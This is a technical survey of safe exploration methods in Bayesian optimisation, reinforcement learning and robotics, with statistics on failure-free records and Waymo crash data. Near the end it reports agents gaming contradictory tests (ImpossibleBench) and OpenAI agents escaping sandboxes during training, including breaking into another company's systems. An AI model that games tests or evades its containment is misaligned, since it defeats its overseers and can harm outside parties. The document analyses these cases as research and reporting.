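Fiedler and colleagues take the GP out of the safety decision altogether. LoSBO (Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization) assumes a Lipschitz constant L and a hard limit E on the error of any reading. After a reading y at x, it certifies every x′ for which

y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.

The rover in the one-dimensional example followed the same rule.

The proof uses SafeOpt's safety argument, with y − E as the lower bound at x. The result holds with certainty if L and E are correct. The GP chooses where to measure next, but a wrong kernel or a small β can make LoSBO slow but not unsafe. Engineers can even adjust β during a run; in SafeOpt, this would undermine the guarantee.

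LoSBO had no violations and the best performance in the table, but the comparison favoured it. Measurement errors in these runs never exceeded 0.01, and LoSBO allowed for 0.02, whereas SafeOpt's range at an input it had just measured was about fifty times as wide. An engineer who knew the noise less precisely would see a smaller advantage from LoSBO. Both algorithms also received a Lipschitz constant calculated from the true function, which nobody has in practice.

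Fiedler and colleagues set E to twice the true error limit to prevent false alarms. Suppose errors can reach 0.1 and a certified spot has a true margin of 0.05. The spot is safe, but the reading there could be −0.05, and an operator might respond with an emergency stop. With E = 0.2, every newly certified spot has a margin of at least 0.1, so its readings are never negative.

LoSBO has no theorem about how much it will explore. SafeOpt's exploration proof doesn't carry over because it relies on the same GP to certify and choose decisions. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO explores poorly in some cases, though they found none in their experiments.

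The deeper objection is that finite data can't bound the Lipschitz constant L either, just as they can't bound the RKHS norm. Tokmak and colleagues point out that L and the noise limit E are usually both unknown, and consider L about as hard to estimate as the norm. The case for LoSBO is that engineers can reason about a slope. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation, and know of no comparable way to derive an RKHS norm. The noise limit is still a real restriction, because Gaussian noise has no maximum. If an engineer sets E at three standard deviations, there is about a 2.7% chance that at least one of 20 readings will be too high by more than E.

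Each reading certifies a ball around the measured point, so a variant called LoS-GP-UCB can search each ball directly, without the grid that makes SafeOpt impractical in more than about three dimensions. A grid with 100 values per dimension has a million points in three dimensions and a trillion in six.

### Estimating the norm during the run

*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) keeps the norm but lets the algorithm revise its estimate as readings arrive. A neural network, trained on artificial functions with known norms, makes the first estimate. The algorithm then generates thousands of random functions that agree with the readings so far and calculates their norms. It accepts the estimate only if it exceeds the average of these norms by a margin that allows for the finite number of functions. If the estimate still fails this test after a set maximum number of functions, the algorithm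 multiplies it by a safety factor.

With few readings, the random functions vary widely and the required estimate is high. For a function with a true norm of 1, the estimate was 5.71 after 5 readings, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. SafeOpt instead keeps the value the engineer chose at the start.

The theorem assumes that the true norm is no larger than the average norm of infinitely many such random functions. Whether this holds depends on settings the engineer chooses, such as how large the random bumps can be. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that one can construct functions that violate it. In one test, they deliberately made the bumps too small for a function with a norm of 2. PACSBO stayed safe, while SafeOpt with B = 0.4 did not. But the theorem doesn't explain PACSBO's safety there, because a check against functions that are too smooth shows very little, so the neural network's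 estimate had to be good enough by itself.

The 2025 paper replaces the average with something close to a percentile and adds a safety theorem for the whole algorithm. In the experiments, the algorithm generated 1,000 random functions. It could discard up to about 78 functions with the largest norms and use the largest remaining norm as B. The neural network's estimate can only make the algorithm more cautious. The theorem assumes that the true norm comes from the same probability distribution as those of the random functions, in which case it will rarely be among the largest 8%.

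The guarantee combines two probabilities, one for the norm estimate and one for the noise. In the experiments, they are 90% and 99%, so the whole run is safe with a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. This bound itself holds with 99% confidence, because the random functions could be unrepresentative. A guarantee that allows 11% of runs to fail is too weak for most machines. An engineer can require a higher probability of safety, but this raises the norm estimate and slows exploration.

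In a test with 200 functions, the estimate was too low for only 2, while the guarantee allowed for about 20. The researchers built these functions in much the same way as the random ones, so the theorem's main assumption held almost by construction. They concede that a real function is fixed by nature and that nobody can sample from the distribution it came from, so the assumption is a prior belief about the function.

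The algorithm also estimates separate norms for small cubes around the readings, so a function that is rough in one region doesn't slow exploration everywhere else. This also lets the algorithm use a fine grid inside each cube.

Tokmak and colleagues tested this version on six simulated control tasks, including a lunar lander and a walking robot. They first trained a policy for each task, then changed the conditions, for example by adding wind, and let the algorithm tune a correction of one to eight numbers. It improved the reward in all six tasks without breaking the safety limit. SafeOpt with a low norm often broke the limit, in some cases crashing the lander, and with a high norm it mostly explored too little or stopped early. On the two tasks with six and eight numbers, SafeOpt barely explored even with a low norm because its grid was too coarse. These results show how a bad guess for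 B affects SafeOpt, but not how the two algorithms compare when the guess is good.

### Controlling the share of violations

Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, drop all assumptions about the constraint function. In exchange, they allow some violations but guarantee that these make up at most a chosen share α of the trials. Their method, SAFE-BOCP, adjusts the width of the GP's ranges using online conformal prediction, which corrects a model's uncertainty using feedback on its past errors.

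The method keeps a running score Δ. After each trial it adds

η(e − a),

where e is 1 if the trial was unsafe and 0 otherwise, a is a target slightly below α, and η sets the speed of adjustment. A higher score widens the ranges. Once the score reaches 1, they become infinitely wide, and the method may use only the decisions that the engineer certified at the start.

Suppose an engineer plans 100 trials and tolerates 10 violations. With η = 1 and a starting score of zero, the paper's formula gives a target of about 0.081. At first the method uses the GP's mean with no safety margin. If the first trial is unsafe, the score rises to 0.92 and the method then subtracts about 1.75 standard deviations. If the next trial is also unsafe, the score rises to 1.84. Each safe trial lowers it by 0.081, so the method must repeat certified decisions 11 times before it can explore again.

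The guarantee holds for any constraint function, however irregular, because it follows from this bookkeeping. The engineer only has to supply a safe starting decision and exact feedback on whether each trial was safe. For noisy feedback, a second version adds a further margin and keeps the violation rate below α with a chosen probability. This version requires a known limit on how often large errors occur.

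The method does not limit how bad a violation can be, and the first violation can happen on the first trial. Like the test for discarding unsafe machines, it therefore suits only tasks where failures are survivable, such as screening molecules for side effects.

### Safety critics and filters in deep reinforcement learning

Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network as the policy and often trains it over millions of steps, far more than an exact GP can process. Many methods therefore learn a safety critic, a second network that estimates how likely an action is to end in failure. A typical critic learns the value

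Q(s,a) = E[c(s′) + (1 − c(s′)) · γ · Q(s′,a′)],

where s′ is the next state, a′ is the policy's next action, and c(s′) is 1 if s′ is a failure and 0 otherwise. This resembles the equation for the feasible zone in safe equilibrium exploration, but with an average in place of the worst case. A safety filter can then block any action whose value exceeds a threshold.

Discounting can give a low value to a failure that is certain but distant. With γ = 0.9, a certain crash at the 30th step has a value of only 0.047. A filter with a threshold of 0.1 would allow the action, even though the crash may be unavoidable afterwards.

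Critics also have trouble learning about failures that have never happened. If there are no failures in the training data, Q = 0 everywhere fits the data perfectly. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) solves this by collecting examples of violations before the task begins and training the critic on them. When the critic predicts danger, a separate recovery policy takes control. The safety limits therefore don't apply to the initial data, which must be collected in a simulator or where failures do little harm.

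Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, train a critic to overestimate the risk of actions that the data don't cover. In simulated navigation, manipulation and walking tasks, their method had far fewer failures during training than the alternatives, but it did not eliminate them and still learns from those that occur.

*Learning Barrier Certificates* (Luo and Ma, 2021) aims for zero violations during training. Its algorithm, CRABS, needs only a safe initial policy, which may earn little reward, and no other data. It learns a model of the dynamics together with a barrier function, and it searches for states where the model predicts the system could cross the barrier. The policy may act only inside the region where this search finds no such states. CRABS had no violations on a set of simple pendulum and cart tasks, while earlier methods had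 hundreds before reaching a decent reward. These tasks have only two to four state variables, and the certificate assumes that the learned model is well-calibrated, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network.

#### Separating the filter from the task

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a safety filter need not reduce a policy's final performance, although engineers often expect it to because the filter overrides the policy during learning. The paper treats the filter as part of the environment, so the policy learns what happens after the filter has corrected its actions.

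The argument is simplest for a perfect filter, which blocks an action only if failure would then be unavoidable. Every policy is safe when it acts through this filter, so none can earn more than the best safe policy. The best safe policy never proposes an action that the filter would block, so it earns the same with or without the filter. The highest reward with the filter is therefore the same as the highest reward that any safe policy can earn. An ordinary learning algorithm that converges to the best policy in the filtered environment will reach this reward without being given the safety limit.

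Both halves of the argument depend on the filter. The system isn't safe if the filter lets a fatal action through, and the best safe policy may no longer be available if it blocks too much. For example, if a car can stop within 40 metres but its filter brakes 60 metres before every wall, the car could never park 10 metres from one, however long it trained. The theorem covers only final performance, so a filter could still slow learning.

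Oh and colleagues tested this in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which robots pursue a goal while avoiding hazards. They observed no violations during training, and the final policies performed at least as well as those trained without a filter. An engineer still needs a reliable model, a known safe set or data from earlier failures to build the filter.

### Language-model agents on impossible tasks

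A filter or a certificate works with a mathematical description of the task, but agents built on large language models usually receive instructions in ordinary language. Some of these instructions can't be carried out. Researchers can test how agents respond by giving them tasks designed to be impossible.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes programming tasks from existing benchmarks impossible by changing their automatic tests to contradict the written specification. For example, if the specification asks for a function that adds two numbers, a changed test might require 2 + 2 to give 5. An agent can pass such a test only by violating the specification, so the share of tasks it passes is its cheating rate.

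On one set of altered software repair tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76%. The agents' methods included editing the tests, writing special cases for the tested inputs, and redefining what it means for two values to be equal. Hiding the tests from the agents nearly eliminated cheating, but it also removed feedback that agents use on ordinary tasks. Some models cheated much less when they had an explicit way to stop and report the conflict.

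The cheating rate does not include cases where an agent fails the tests but tells the user that the work is finished. To measure these false claims, researchers would have to compare the agent's final message with what it did.

Benchmarks for agents that operate a computer test for infeasibility more directly. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has 369 tasks, of which 30 are infeasible, for example because they require a feature that the software doesn't have. An agent gets credit for these by declaring that the task can't be done. An agent that declared every task infeasible would get all 30 right and score about 8% overall, so a good result on the infeasible tasks means little unless we also know how often the agent wrongly declares feasible tasks infeasible.

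As with formal certificates, false reports of infeasibility can outnumber true ones when most tasks are feasible. On OSWorld's mix of feasible and infeasible tasks, an agent that recognised 90% of the infeasible tasks and wrongly gave up on 10% of the feasible ones would report infeasibility about 61 times and be right 27 times.

An agent's report is therefore not an infeasibility certificate. It usually means that the agent tried several approaches and none worked, which is the same evidence a motion planner's timeout provides. An agent can help produce a certificate if it is required to identify the contradiction. In the programming example, it could return the sentence in the specification and the test that conflicts with it, and a person or a simple program could check that no function satisfies both.

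## Experiments on physical machines

Nobody knows the true safety function of a physical machine, so researchers can't compare the certified set with the true safe set. They can only run the learner and count the violations. In most published trials, the machine already works and the learner adjusts a few controller settings.

### Tuning a quadrotor

Berkenkamp and colleagues ran SafeOpt on a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small four-rotor drone, while overhead cameras tracked its position. In each five-second trial, the drone had to move to a point one metre away. SafeOpt tuned two numbers that set how hard the drone corrected its position and how strongly it damped its speed. The starting values gave a stable but poor controller, and the permitted range deliberately included values certain to cause a crash. The only limit was that no pair of values could perform significantly worse than the starting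 pair. SafeOpt tried 30 pairs without breaking this limit, and the best one moved the drone quickly and smoothly.

In a second experiment, with a more sophisticated controller, the drone crashed badly when the researchers again set a limit only on performance. The performance score in the first experiment had also penalised speed, tilt and rotation. This time it measured only the distance from the target position, so the fastest reactions scored best. Very fast reactions also amplify sensor noise, which can make a drone crash. SafeOpt's theorem doesn't rule out such crashes, because it covers only the limits that the engineer specifies.

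The researchers then added a limit of 0.5 radians per second (about 29 degrees per second) on how fast the drone could rotate. The limit was tight, since the manoeuvre is difficult to fly at less than 0.4 radians per second. SafeOpt stayed within both limits and increased the damping, which let the drone react slightly faster without rotating too fast.

In the last experiments, the drone flew a circle with a radius of 1 metre. SafeOpt found good settings at 1 metre per second and used the data from those flights to certify settings for higher speeds. The drone reached 1.8 metres per second, which more than triples the sideways acceleration, without breaking a limit. Above that speed, it would have exceeded the permitted average error of 20 centimetres.

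### Particle accelerators

SwissFEL, a Swiss research laser that makes X-ray pulses from fast electrons, has hundreds of adjustable settings, far too many for SafeOpt's grid. *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019) introduces SafeLineBO, which runs SafeOpt along one line through the space of settings, then chooses a new line through the best point found. SafeLineBO can fail where SafeOpt would succeed, for example when the safe region is U-shaped and a straight line from one arm to the other leaves it.

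SafeLineBO tuned up to 40 settings on the SwissFEL laser, although only one run used all 40. The safety limit was a minimum pulse energy, because the monitors that detect stray electrons were unavailable. The trial therefore tested whether the laser stayed useful during tuning, but not whether the method would protect it from damage. SafeLineBO kept the pulse energy above the minimum, and after 600 steps (about 15 minutes) the energy was higher than with the previous expert setting.

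Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022), in *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*, tuned HIPA, a proton accelerator at the same institute, under limits meant to prevent damage. Its beam has an average power of 1.3 megawatts, and protons that stray from it can damage the machine. HIPA monitors 224 signals, such as beam losses and temperatures, and shuts off the beam if one goes too high. This automatic shutdown, called an interlock, made the experiment possible, because a violation would normally cause a delay rather than damage. However, it stops the beam before the system records the violation, so the learner can't see how far the signal exceeded its limit.

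The learner adjusted the beam's focusing magnets to reduce losses. The researchers began at about a twentieth of full intensity with five magnets, which they had deliberately set badly. Every version of the safe method reduced the losses without violating the limits. Two methods that ignored the limits triggered the interlock, after 12 and 19 steps.

At full intensity, with 16 magnets, two of three safe runs finished without triggering an interlock. The third, which searched along one magnet's setting at a time, triggered one after 110 steps. Kirschner and colleagues suspect two causes. They had used no safety margin, so noise could push a signal over its limit. They had also combined all 224 signals into one by taking their maximum, which has a kink wherever a different signal becomes the highest. Their kernel rules out functions with kinks, so the theorem doesn't apply.

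In the low-intensity experiment, limiting each step to 10% of the permitted range also saved time. A version without this limit took about 1.5 times as long, because the accelerator's own feedback systems needed longer to settle after large changes.

### Robot arms

*Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) describes CoLSafe, which replaces SafeOpt's Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby readings. In one trial, a seven-joint Franka arm had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. CoLSafe started from the manufacturer's controller and scaled three of its values, which determine how stiffly the arm follows its path in each direction. It had no failures and improved performance faster than SafeOpt.

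The average is also much faster to compute. By the end of a 410-episode simulation, SafeOpt needed about an hour to choose its next setting, while CoLSafe needed 12.3 seconds. But CoLSafe had stopped expanding its safe set by episode 60, and SafeOpt eventually certified a larger one.

Neither algorithm can cross a gap between two safe regions. *GoSafe* (2021) presents a method that can cross such gaps. It tries settings outside the certified region and switches to a backup controller if the machine might otherwise fail. On a machine with a rotating arm, GoSafe found a second safe region with a slightly better controller. A competing method that tolerates violations during its search failed 10 times in one test and 7 times in another, enough to severely damage a more fragile machine. GoSafe's successor, GoSafeOpt, extends the approach to robot arms, whose states have more components.

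These methods tune a controller, but an arm may also have to learn about the objects around it. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends GoOSE to actions with random results, such as a push that may or may not tip an object. When the number of states is finite, the method enters a state only if it has a route there and back on which no possible slip would take it outside the safe set. In 80 simulated runs where only 35% of moves went exactly as intended, it never broke the safety limit. A version of GoOSE that ignored the randomness broke the limit in 65% of runs.

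In the physical test, a Franka arm with a spatula had to cross a table partly blocked by Pringles cans filled with different amounts of rock and foam. The arm had to push the cans to find out which would move aside without tipping too far. It succeeded in both arrangements tested. An arm that headed straight for the goal knocked cans over, which shows that the task was dangerous but not that modelling the randomness helped.

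The simulated version of this task is better evidence because it includes a comparison with the method based on GoOSE. That method broke the limit in 51% of 55 runs. Shinde and colleagues' method broke it in 3.6% or 0% of runs, depending on the assumed amount of randomness. If the true violation rate were 3.6%, two physical runs would still both be safe 93% of the time.

The version for objects also relaxes the guarantee. It doesn't ensure that the robot can return. In the simulations, whenever it couldn't certify any target as safe, it reduced β by 1%, down to a fixed minimum, so that the robot required less evidence of safety.

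### Spinal-cord stimulation

Researchers have also tried safe exploration on patients, as in the earlier example of the physician choosing stimulation patterns. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) reports a clinical experiment that aimed to help tetraplegic patients grip objects without undesirable side effects. It used StageOpt, which first expands the safe region and then looks for the best option inside it. StageOpt chose which electrodes to use, and the researchers exhaustively searched a narrow range of stimulation frequencies and strengths.

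StageOpt tried no unsafe patterns. The physicians were confident that it had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 iterations. This was a clinical judgement, since patterns that StageOpt never tried could also have been safe.

A safe starting point for one patient may be unsafe for another. *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters* warns that slightly too much current in the wrong place can start a seizure, and that sensitivity varies between patients. In its simulations, standard Bayesian optimisation oversampled the edges of the permitted range when the treatment had a small effect, as most treatments in neurology and psychiatry do. If one edge is the strongest permitted current, the extra samples there are the riskiest for the patient.

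### How much a run without violations can show

SafeOpt's theorem limits the chance of any violation during a run, so the drone's 30 safe settings count as one test of that guarantee. A method that failed in half of all runs would pass such a test half the time. The settings weren't independent trials, because SafeOpt chose each one using the earlier results, but even 30 independent trials without a violation would be compatible with a violation rate of nearly 10% per trial.

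An experiment without failures is also weak evidence that a method keeps the machine safe if most of the permitted settings are safe anyway. This is a particular concern when the learner starts from a manufacturer's controller and changes only three values. The HIPA and GoSafe experiments are more informative because methods without the same protection failed on the same machines.

Most of the assumptions behind these trials were choices made by engineers:

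| Trial | Set by hand | How the researchers checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | Kernel settings, √β = 2 | Flights suggested that the kernel settings for the second controller were conservative |
| HIPA | Kernel settings, safety margin, largest step | Plots let experts inspect the predicted safe settings |
| Franka arm, CoLSafe | Lipschitz constant, width of the average | They varied the width in simulation but assumed the constant |
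| Franka arm, cans | Kernel settings, amount of randomness | They varied the amount of randomness in simulation |

These checks can reveal a bad setting but can't prove that a setting is valid. The drone experiment used √β = 2, the same shortcut that led to violations in 29% of simulated runs on the worst function. Kirschner and colleagues acknowledge that no method can guarantee safety if the machine behaves in a way the model doesn't capture.

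### Control barrier functions and a humanoid robot

Engineers can avoid these risks by doing all the learning in simulation. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, did this for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, using a control barrier function (CBF). As in the cruise control example, this function, written h, is negative only in unsafe states. For a robot near an obstacle, h can be the distance between them. The robot must satisfy

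dh/dt ≥ −αh,

which limits how fast h can fall. With α = 1 per second, a robot 2 metres from the obstacle may approach at up to 2 metres per second. At half a metre the maximum is 0.5 metres per second, and at zero distance the robot may not approach at all. The distance can shrink at most exponentially, so it never becomes negative.

A safety filter enforces this condition by making the smallest possible change to the proposed velocity v. Let a be the gradient of h, which points in the direction in which h rises fastest, and let b = −αh. If a·v is at least b, the velocity is safe and the filter leaves it alone. Otherwise the filter replaces it with

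v + (b − a·v)a / ‖a‖².

Suppose the obstacle is half a metre straight ahead, and the policy proposes moving forward at 2 metres per second and sideways at 1. The filter reduces the forward speed to 0.5 metres per second and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

CBF-RL uses this filter during training and adds a penalty to the reward whenever the filter has to intervene, so the policy learns to propose safe velocities itself. A theorem shows that the condition still holds approximately when the controller acts in short time steps, with an error that shrinks to zero as the steps get shorter. But the theorem assumes that the robot can set its velocity directly, whereas a humanoid has momentum and can't stop instantly.

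The researchers first tested the method on a simulated robot moving among obstacles in two dimensions. The table shows the share of 1,000 random environments in which the robot reached the goal.

| Training method | Filter on during the test | Filter off during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

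When the filter was switched off, a policy trained with the filter alone did worse than a policy with no safety training, presumably because it had come to rely on the filter's corrections. The penalty accounts for most of the success without a filter. Adding the filter during training raised success by only 0.8 percentage points, although the gain was 4.1 points when random disturbances affected the robot's motion. Even for the best policy, switching off the filter raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%.

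The physical G1 ran without a filter because filters are hard to use on a humanoid with noisy sensors and limited computing power. When commanded to walk into obstacles, it changed its velocity to avoid them. It also climbed stairs with steps 30 centimetres high. With a policy trained without the CBF, the robot caught its feet on the steps and stumbled.

This is safe transfer rather than safe exploration on the machine, because the policy was fixed before the robot started the course and the robot took no actions in order to learn. During training, the filter prevented only simulated collisions, which would have done no harm. On the robot, nothing enforces the barrier condition, so safety depends on how well the policy learned it and how closely the simulator matches the real world.

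## Records from systems in use

A system in everyday use goes through far more trials than any laboratory experiment, but its serious failures may still be so rare that the record contains none. Even then, the record gives an upper bound on the failure rate that is easy to calculate.

### What a failure-free record proves

Suppose each trial fails with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others. The probability of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

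(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. After 1,000 trials, the bound is about 0.3%. The approximation is slightly too high for short records. For 10 trials, it gives 30% instead of 26%.

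The bound isn't an estimate of the failure rate. A machine that never fails and one that fails once in 100,000 trials will both usually complete 1,000 trials without a failure, so the record isn't enough to distinguish them.

The 3 rises to 4.7 after one failure, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three. A system that has failed once therefore needs about 58% more trials to support the same claim as one that has never failed.

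The rule also assumes that someone notices every failure and that future use will resemble past use. Failures are unlikely to be independent in a fleet of cars running the same software, because a power cut that turns off a city's traffic lights can expose the same flaw in hundreds of them at once.

### RAND's mileage calculation

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars by treating each mile as a trial. Americans were dying in road crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet has to drive

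3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. Google's fleet, which later became Waymo, had driven 1.3 million miles by 2015.

Even a good car would probably fail this test of driving 275 million miles without causing a death. A car as safe as a human driver would cause an average of three deaths over that distance and would have a 5% chance of causing none. A car with half the human death rate would pass about 22% of the time.

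Estimating the death rate takes many more miles than bounding it. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an estimate accurate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Halving the tolerance quadruples the distance, as in the sample bounds for planning. Injuries are much easier to study because they are more common. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to bound a system's injury rate at the human level.

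### What driverless fleets have shown

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The total three months earlier was just over 220 million (Waymo, 2026), so the fleet was adding about 50 million miles a quarter.

The total is almost exactly RAND's 275 million miles, but the record includes deaths. *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes three fatal crashes involving a Waymo, none of which appeared to be the Waymo's fault. A crash in San Francisco killed one person, and a motorcyclist died in Arizona after hitting a Waymo. The third crash, in Dallas, happened in August, after the period the mileage covers.

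If the first two deaths are the only ones in that period, the upper bound is 6.3 divided by 271.3 million miles, or about 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles, twice RAND's benchmark for human drivers. Leaving them out because Waymo wasn't at fault would lower the bound to 1.1, but the benchmark includes deaths regardless of fault. It also covers freeways and every kind of vehicle, so it is only a rough comparison for robotaxis on city streets. Waymo makes no claim about deaths because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result.

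The evidence on injuries is much stronger. The approximate counts below follow from Waymo's published differences and percentages.

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| An airbag deployment | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |

Three serious crashes give an upper bound of 7.8, which is 13% of the expected 58, so chance alone can't explain the difference. The remaining doubt is whether the human figure is the right one.

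Waymo calculates the expected number of crashes from police reports and state mileage data for passenger vehicles on the same types of road. It gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most, and assumes that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 700, and the reduction would still be about 74%. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is a peer-reviewed version of the comparison at 56.7 million miles of driving.

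Kusano works for Waymo, so an outside check is valuable. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes, which is close to Waymo's own figure. In San Francisco, Waymo had only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, and in Austin, where the sample was small, its rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

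#### Cities with no serious crashes

Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in three cities, because it had none there. The 3/n rule shows how much each of these records is worth:

| City | Miles driven | Serious crashes expected from human drivers | Upper bound for Waymo, per million miles | Human rate, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
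| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The record in Los Angeles shows a large improvement. The record in Atlanta doesn't yet show an improvement in serious crashes, because a fleet with the human crash rate would have about a 15% chance of driving the same distance without one. Atlanta does have enough data to show an improvement in crashes causing any injury, with about 7 where human drivers would have had about 56.

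#### Claims the record does not support

The data support the claim that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than the average driver on surface streets in these cities. That average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so the data don't show how Waymo's cars compare with a sober, attentive driver. Waymo excludes freeways from the comparison, none of the cities gets much snow, and the human figures aren't adjusted for the time of day.

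The reduction also depends on the type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. The same software could therefore produce a different overall reduction on roads with a different mix of crashes.

Nobody can make the same comparison for Waymo's competitors. American companies have to report their crashes, but not how many miles they drive, and IIHS found that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Crash counts alone can be misleading. Waymo's reported crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times, but the company was also putting more cars on the road.

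### Why a software update weakens the record

The 3/n rule assumes that the failure rate stays fixed, but a software update can change it. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026), Waymo's record goes back to September 2020. Most of Waymo's analyses pool data from every software version since then. Waymo says it does this because dividing the miles between versions would leave too few for each.

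Human drivers have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. To show that its rate is lower, a single version of the driving software would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash. At 50 million miles a quarter, the whole fleet would take almost four weeks to drive that far, and about 16 months to drive RAND's 275 million miles. If engineers replace a version sooner, its record will be too short to support the claim.

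The pooled record can also hide a bad update. Suppose a new version has serious crashes as often as human drivers do, which is about 15 to 20 times as often as the older versions. It would have about two serious crashes in its first 10 million miles. Waymo's total would then be five in 281 million miles, still more than 90% below the human rate.

Miles driven before an update remain useful if the update changed nothing that affects safety, but engineers need other evidence to establish that. Waymo tests each new version against the company's acceptance criteria before releasing it, and later uses the road record to check that process.

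When a system learns while in use, every policy change is a software update. A long run without failures is therefore evidence about the learning method, but it may be weak evidence about the current policy, which may have been in use for only a few trials.

### Language-model agents in training

When companies train language-model agents with reinforcement learning, the agents explore by running code and using other software. They may find unintended ways to earn the reward, as in the tests on impossible tasks.

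OpenAI does some of this training and testing in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers that restrict what code an agent can run and what it can affect outside them. In 2026, the company reported several cases in which agents acted outside the environments meant to contain them.

In July, agents in an evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training for two weeks and announced stronger controls on August 18. On September 20, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access sent queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI disclosed this on September 25 and again paused training of its most advanced models.

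OpenAI resumed training its frontier models on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On October 23, it announced that it now trains these models without internet access. Agents that need to practise browsing use an "offline world" of stored web pages, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI intends to keep this arrangement until its safeguards improve, but hasn't said what improvements would be enough.

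### How a sandbox compares with a safety theorem

Exploration theory usually assumes that mistakes are reversible, and a working sandbox makes this true. If an agent deletes every file on a virtual computer, engineers can discard it and start a new one. They can't undo an attack on another company or the release of a private image, and Kahn reports that OpenAI's agents did both. Removing internet access therefore limits the harm exploration can do. Like a perfect safety filter, it works for any policy the agent learns, so engineers don't have to predict the agent's behaviour.

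The guarantee holds only if the isolation does, and nobody has proved a bound on how often the isolation fails. SageDynX's guarantee relies on a set of models that very probably includes the true dynamics. No comparable set exists for everything a language-model agent might do to the software around it. No Lipschitz constant is known either, and two commands that differ by one character can have completely different effects.

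OpenAI tested the sandbox by having other agents try to break out of it. The agents found ways to get limited internet access through almost every service that still had an outside connection, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. They also found flaws in the isolation between virtual computers and the machines that host them. OpenAI reports it has fixed what they found. These tests made the sandbox safer, but a failed search for further flaws doesn't prove there are none, just as a motion planner's timeout doesn't prove that no path exists.

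Offline training also postpones some of the risk. Stored pages don't react to an agent as live websites do, so the agent may not encounter some situations until after its release. Engineers who train a robot in simulation face the same problem.

### What an incident report can establish

One confirmed incident proves that a failure is possible, no matter how many earlier runs had none. The September incident, for example, showed that the controls OpenAI had announced in August weren't sufficient to contain the agent.

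An incident report alone isn't enough to estimate how often such failures happen, because the estimate also requires the number of runs in which one could have occurred. Even with that number, a single incident gives only a rough estimate. One failure in 1,000 independent runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere between about 0.0025% and 0.56%, and the upper figure is more than 200 times the lower.

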